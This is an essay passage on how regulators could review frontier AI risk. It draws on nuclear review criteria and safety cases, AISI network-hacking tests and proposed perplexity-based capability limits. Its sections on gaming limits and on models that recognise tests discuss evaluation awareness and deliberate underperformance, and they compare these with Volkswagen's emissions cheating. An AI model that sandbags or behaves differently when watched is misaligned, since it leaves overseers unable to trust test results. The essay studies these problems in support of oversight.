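The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length would grow by a factor of 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

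Tests go out of date just as fast. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two newer models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the harder test to hold "for a lot longer". The NRC has kept an outdated limit on cladding for 18 years, and even a tenth of that delay would be far too long for AI tests.

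One answer is to keep the harm fixed and change the test. A regulator could rule that five people with a month and $10,000 must not be able to use a model to shut down a hospital. That rule could stay the same for years while the staff replaced the test network every few months, as NRC staff can revise a section of the SRP without changing the regulation behind it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a wide gap between the capability a developer must report and the capability at which it must stop. Suppose the developer must stop at a hacking task that takes an expert 10 hours, and reviewers need three months to respond. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months, so the developer should report a model that can complete a 6.4-hour task. If progress sped up again, reviewers would have less time than they had planned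 for.

### Perplexity and gaming

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a version in which a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

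Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens:

**Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)**

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers track during pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

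The measure is attractive because companies could calculate it on a shared set of texts, and because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

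Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3.

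Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. In the four-token example, cutting the last probability from 0.25 to one in a billion would raise the perplexity from 2.8 to about 356, even with the other three predictions unchanged.

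Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore obey the limit honestly and still make its models more dangerous.

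A stand-in for capability can also fail even if no developer games it. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that figure to decide which models developers had to report, and California's law still uses it to define a frontier model.

Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit anyway, provided that a competent third party enforces it. Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to see whether hidden abilities emerge. It might still be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company changed how it divides text into tokens. But they think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

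The best reply to the gaming objection is that companies will adapt to whatever reviewers want, even if the reviewers have no written criteria and just like a well-argued document. Kaplan's remedy is to track several things together: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The NRC's five criteria for a loss of coolant also apply together. The fourth premise is too strong as stated, but criteria can still be useful if they are hard to game and auditors have a good chance of noticing when a company does.

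### Models that recognise a test

Unlike steel, an AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. In comparisons of one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

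A machine can be built to meet a precise limit only during the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers began to uncover the deception when they measured emissions during ordinary driving.

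For hacking tests, this problem matters mainly when a model does badly. A model that breaks into a network has the ability, whether or not it detected the test, but one that fails might have failed deliberately. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, give it extra training to bring out hidden abilities, or disguise the test. A regulator could require all of these checks, but nobody yet knows what result would be enough to rule out deliberate failure.

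### An illustrative review section

This invented example follows the format of an SRP section. No regulator has proposed it, and its numbers are there only to make the criteria concrete.

**Review of a cyberattack threat model (illustration)**

*Areas of review.* The reviewer examines how the AI model could help someone break into computer systems, or break into them itself against its instructions, and what harm could follow. The review covers the developer's scenarios, tests and safeguards.

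*Underlying requirement.* The duty in the EU's AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

*Acceptance criteria for coverage*

1. The scenarios include an unskilled attacker, an experienced criminal group, a thief with a copy of the model, and the model acting against its instructions.
2. For each of them, the developer considers stolen data, halted services, damaged equipment and attacks that spread to other organisations.
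3. The developer describes its search for scenarios and lists the ones it dropped, with reasons.

*Acceptance criteria for method*

4. Independent testers choose the test network and don't show it to the developer beforehand.
5. The network has active defenders and no planted way in.
6. The testers make at least 59 runs with the model's safeguards off, and report every run, including any that stopped early.
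7. They correct any error in the setup and repeat the affected runs.
8. If the model fails, they check whether it was holding back.

*Acceptance criterion for the result*

9. The model breaks into the network in none of the runs. If it succeeds even once, the developer must instead show that its safeguards would stop five people with a month and $10,000 from getting the same help, and that it can protect the model from theft.

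*Review procedure.* The reviewer writes a list of scenarios before reading the developer's, then compares the two lists. The reviewer also reads the full logs of a random sample of runs and compares the network's defences with those of real companies.

*Evaluation finding.* "The developer has considered a sufficiently broad range of cyberattacks and tested the model by acceptable methods. The results meet the criteria, except for the departures below, which are acceptable for the reasons given."

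The developer lists every criterion it doesn't meet and explains how its alternative satisfies the underlying requirement. The reviewer publishes the reasons for accepting or rejecting each alternative, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

As with the 59 computer runs for peak cladding temperature, 59 failures would give 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is below 5%. After only 12 failures, it could still be as high as 22%. But even a 5% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who could try 20 times without anyone noticing the failures would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator would have to justify whatever number it chose.

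### The UK network test

Zero Energy is the hardest test network AISI has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security than an earlier network and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so on 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

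GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168, so 59 runs would cost roughly $10,000. The models had advantages that an ordinary user attacking a real company wouldn't. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave them extra access at the start.

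| Criterion in the illustration | The Zero Energy test | What a reviewer can check today |
|---|---|---|
| Range of attackers and harms | One model at a time attacks one company network | Whether each listed item is there, but not whether the list is complete |
| Search for scenarios | Outside the test's scope | Whether a record exists; its quality needs judgment |
| Independent testers | AISI built the network and ran the test | Yes |
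| No planted way in | Met | Yes |
| Active defenders | Not met | Whether they were present; how skilled they should be needs judgment |
| At least 59 runs, all reported | 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an interrupted run reported for GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Setup errors corrected | Error disclosed, so the affected runs need repeating | Yes, although judging how much an error mattered is harder |
| Model not holding back | Matters only for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly judgment |
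| No successful runs | Not met by either Astra model | Yes |
| Safeguards stop a team with limited resources | Not tested | Partly, because the result depends on who is on the team |

Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is above 78%. The missing defenders and the setup error both made the attack easier. They would have made a failure more reassuring, as pessimistic assumptions do in an accident analysis, but since the models succeeded, they leave some doubt about how the models would do against a well-defended company.

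Under the illustrative section, it would be up to the company that wants to release the model, not the reviewer, to resolve that doubt. The model has exceeded the limit, so OpenAI could either pay for a new test with defenders and a correct setup, or accept the result and show that its safeguards are good enough. An applicant whose first calculation exceeds a reactor limit has much the same choice.

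AISI had already acknowledged that its earlier test networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A written criterion calling for active defenders would have required someone to explain beforehand why the test could do without them. Whoever wrote the criterion would still have faced a difficult choice about how strong a defence to require, because "active defenders" could mean two students watching a screen or a professional team on duty all night.

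AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems reasonable, but it depends on whether a network with strong security and no defenders counts as a "hardened" target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another evaluator, Irregular, reports success on 39% of its hard challenges with real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the hardest group. A company that could choose its test after seeing the results might cite only the hardest group, so the regulator should name the test in advance.

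### Criteria or a free-form safety case

In a safety case, the developer makes its own argument and the reviewer judges whether it is sound. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted this approach in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Several AI developers now mention safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Safety cases are easy to adapt when circumstances change. Researchers at AISI have written a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI could hardly use that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra after the Zero Energy test, so it would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. It could do so in a safety case as soon as the need arose, but the writers of explicit criteria would have to foresee that need.

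Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn parts of such arguments into hard standards. They argue that hard standards stay the same, while a safety case should develop with the system from its design until its retirement. They also criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests on evidence without an argument connecting the two. Someone could make the same mistake with the illustrative criteria. Even 59 failed attacks on one network don't show that a model would fail against others, unless the developer explains why that network is representative.

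However, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe. They had also left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when they handed over their work. A reviewer with no expertise in aircraft fires could have found this by counting the open entries.

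Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they lead people to reason badly) and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Both could be right, since Greenblatt is worried about the kind of document that a company writes at the end of development to justify a release.

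### Mixed forms

British nuclear regulation combines safety cases with published principles. The operator writes the case in its own way, and inspectors judge it against the principles, which include numerical targets for risk. Under the SRP, by contrast, an applicant has to justify its approach only where it departs from the criteria. For a new technology, the British arrangement has the advantage that the developer must explain why the whole system is safe, including any part that no criterion covers.

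Some of the AI proposals combine explicit criteria with safety arguments too. Altman and Brockman want shared, measurable limits on capability, but a company would pass each one by arguing that its safeguards are adequate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants clear thresholds for stopping development and a safety case at each formal checkpoint. A board of technical experts with legal authority would decide, so the people who wrote the safety case couldn't approve it themselves.

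For a cyberattack threat model, a regulator could set the minimum list of scenarios, the rules for reporting runs and errors, and the resources attackers are assumed to have. The developer would still have to argue that the test network resembles real ones and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers might spend most of their time on the checklist items and accept the argument because everything else was in order. To reduce this risk, the regulator could give the argument to separate reviewers who hadn't seen the checklist results and ask them to write down the most plausible way the AI model could still cause a disaster. The developer would then have to respond in writing before the regulator made its finding.
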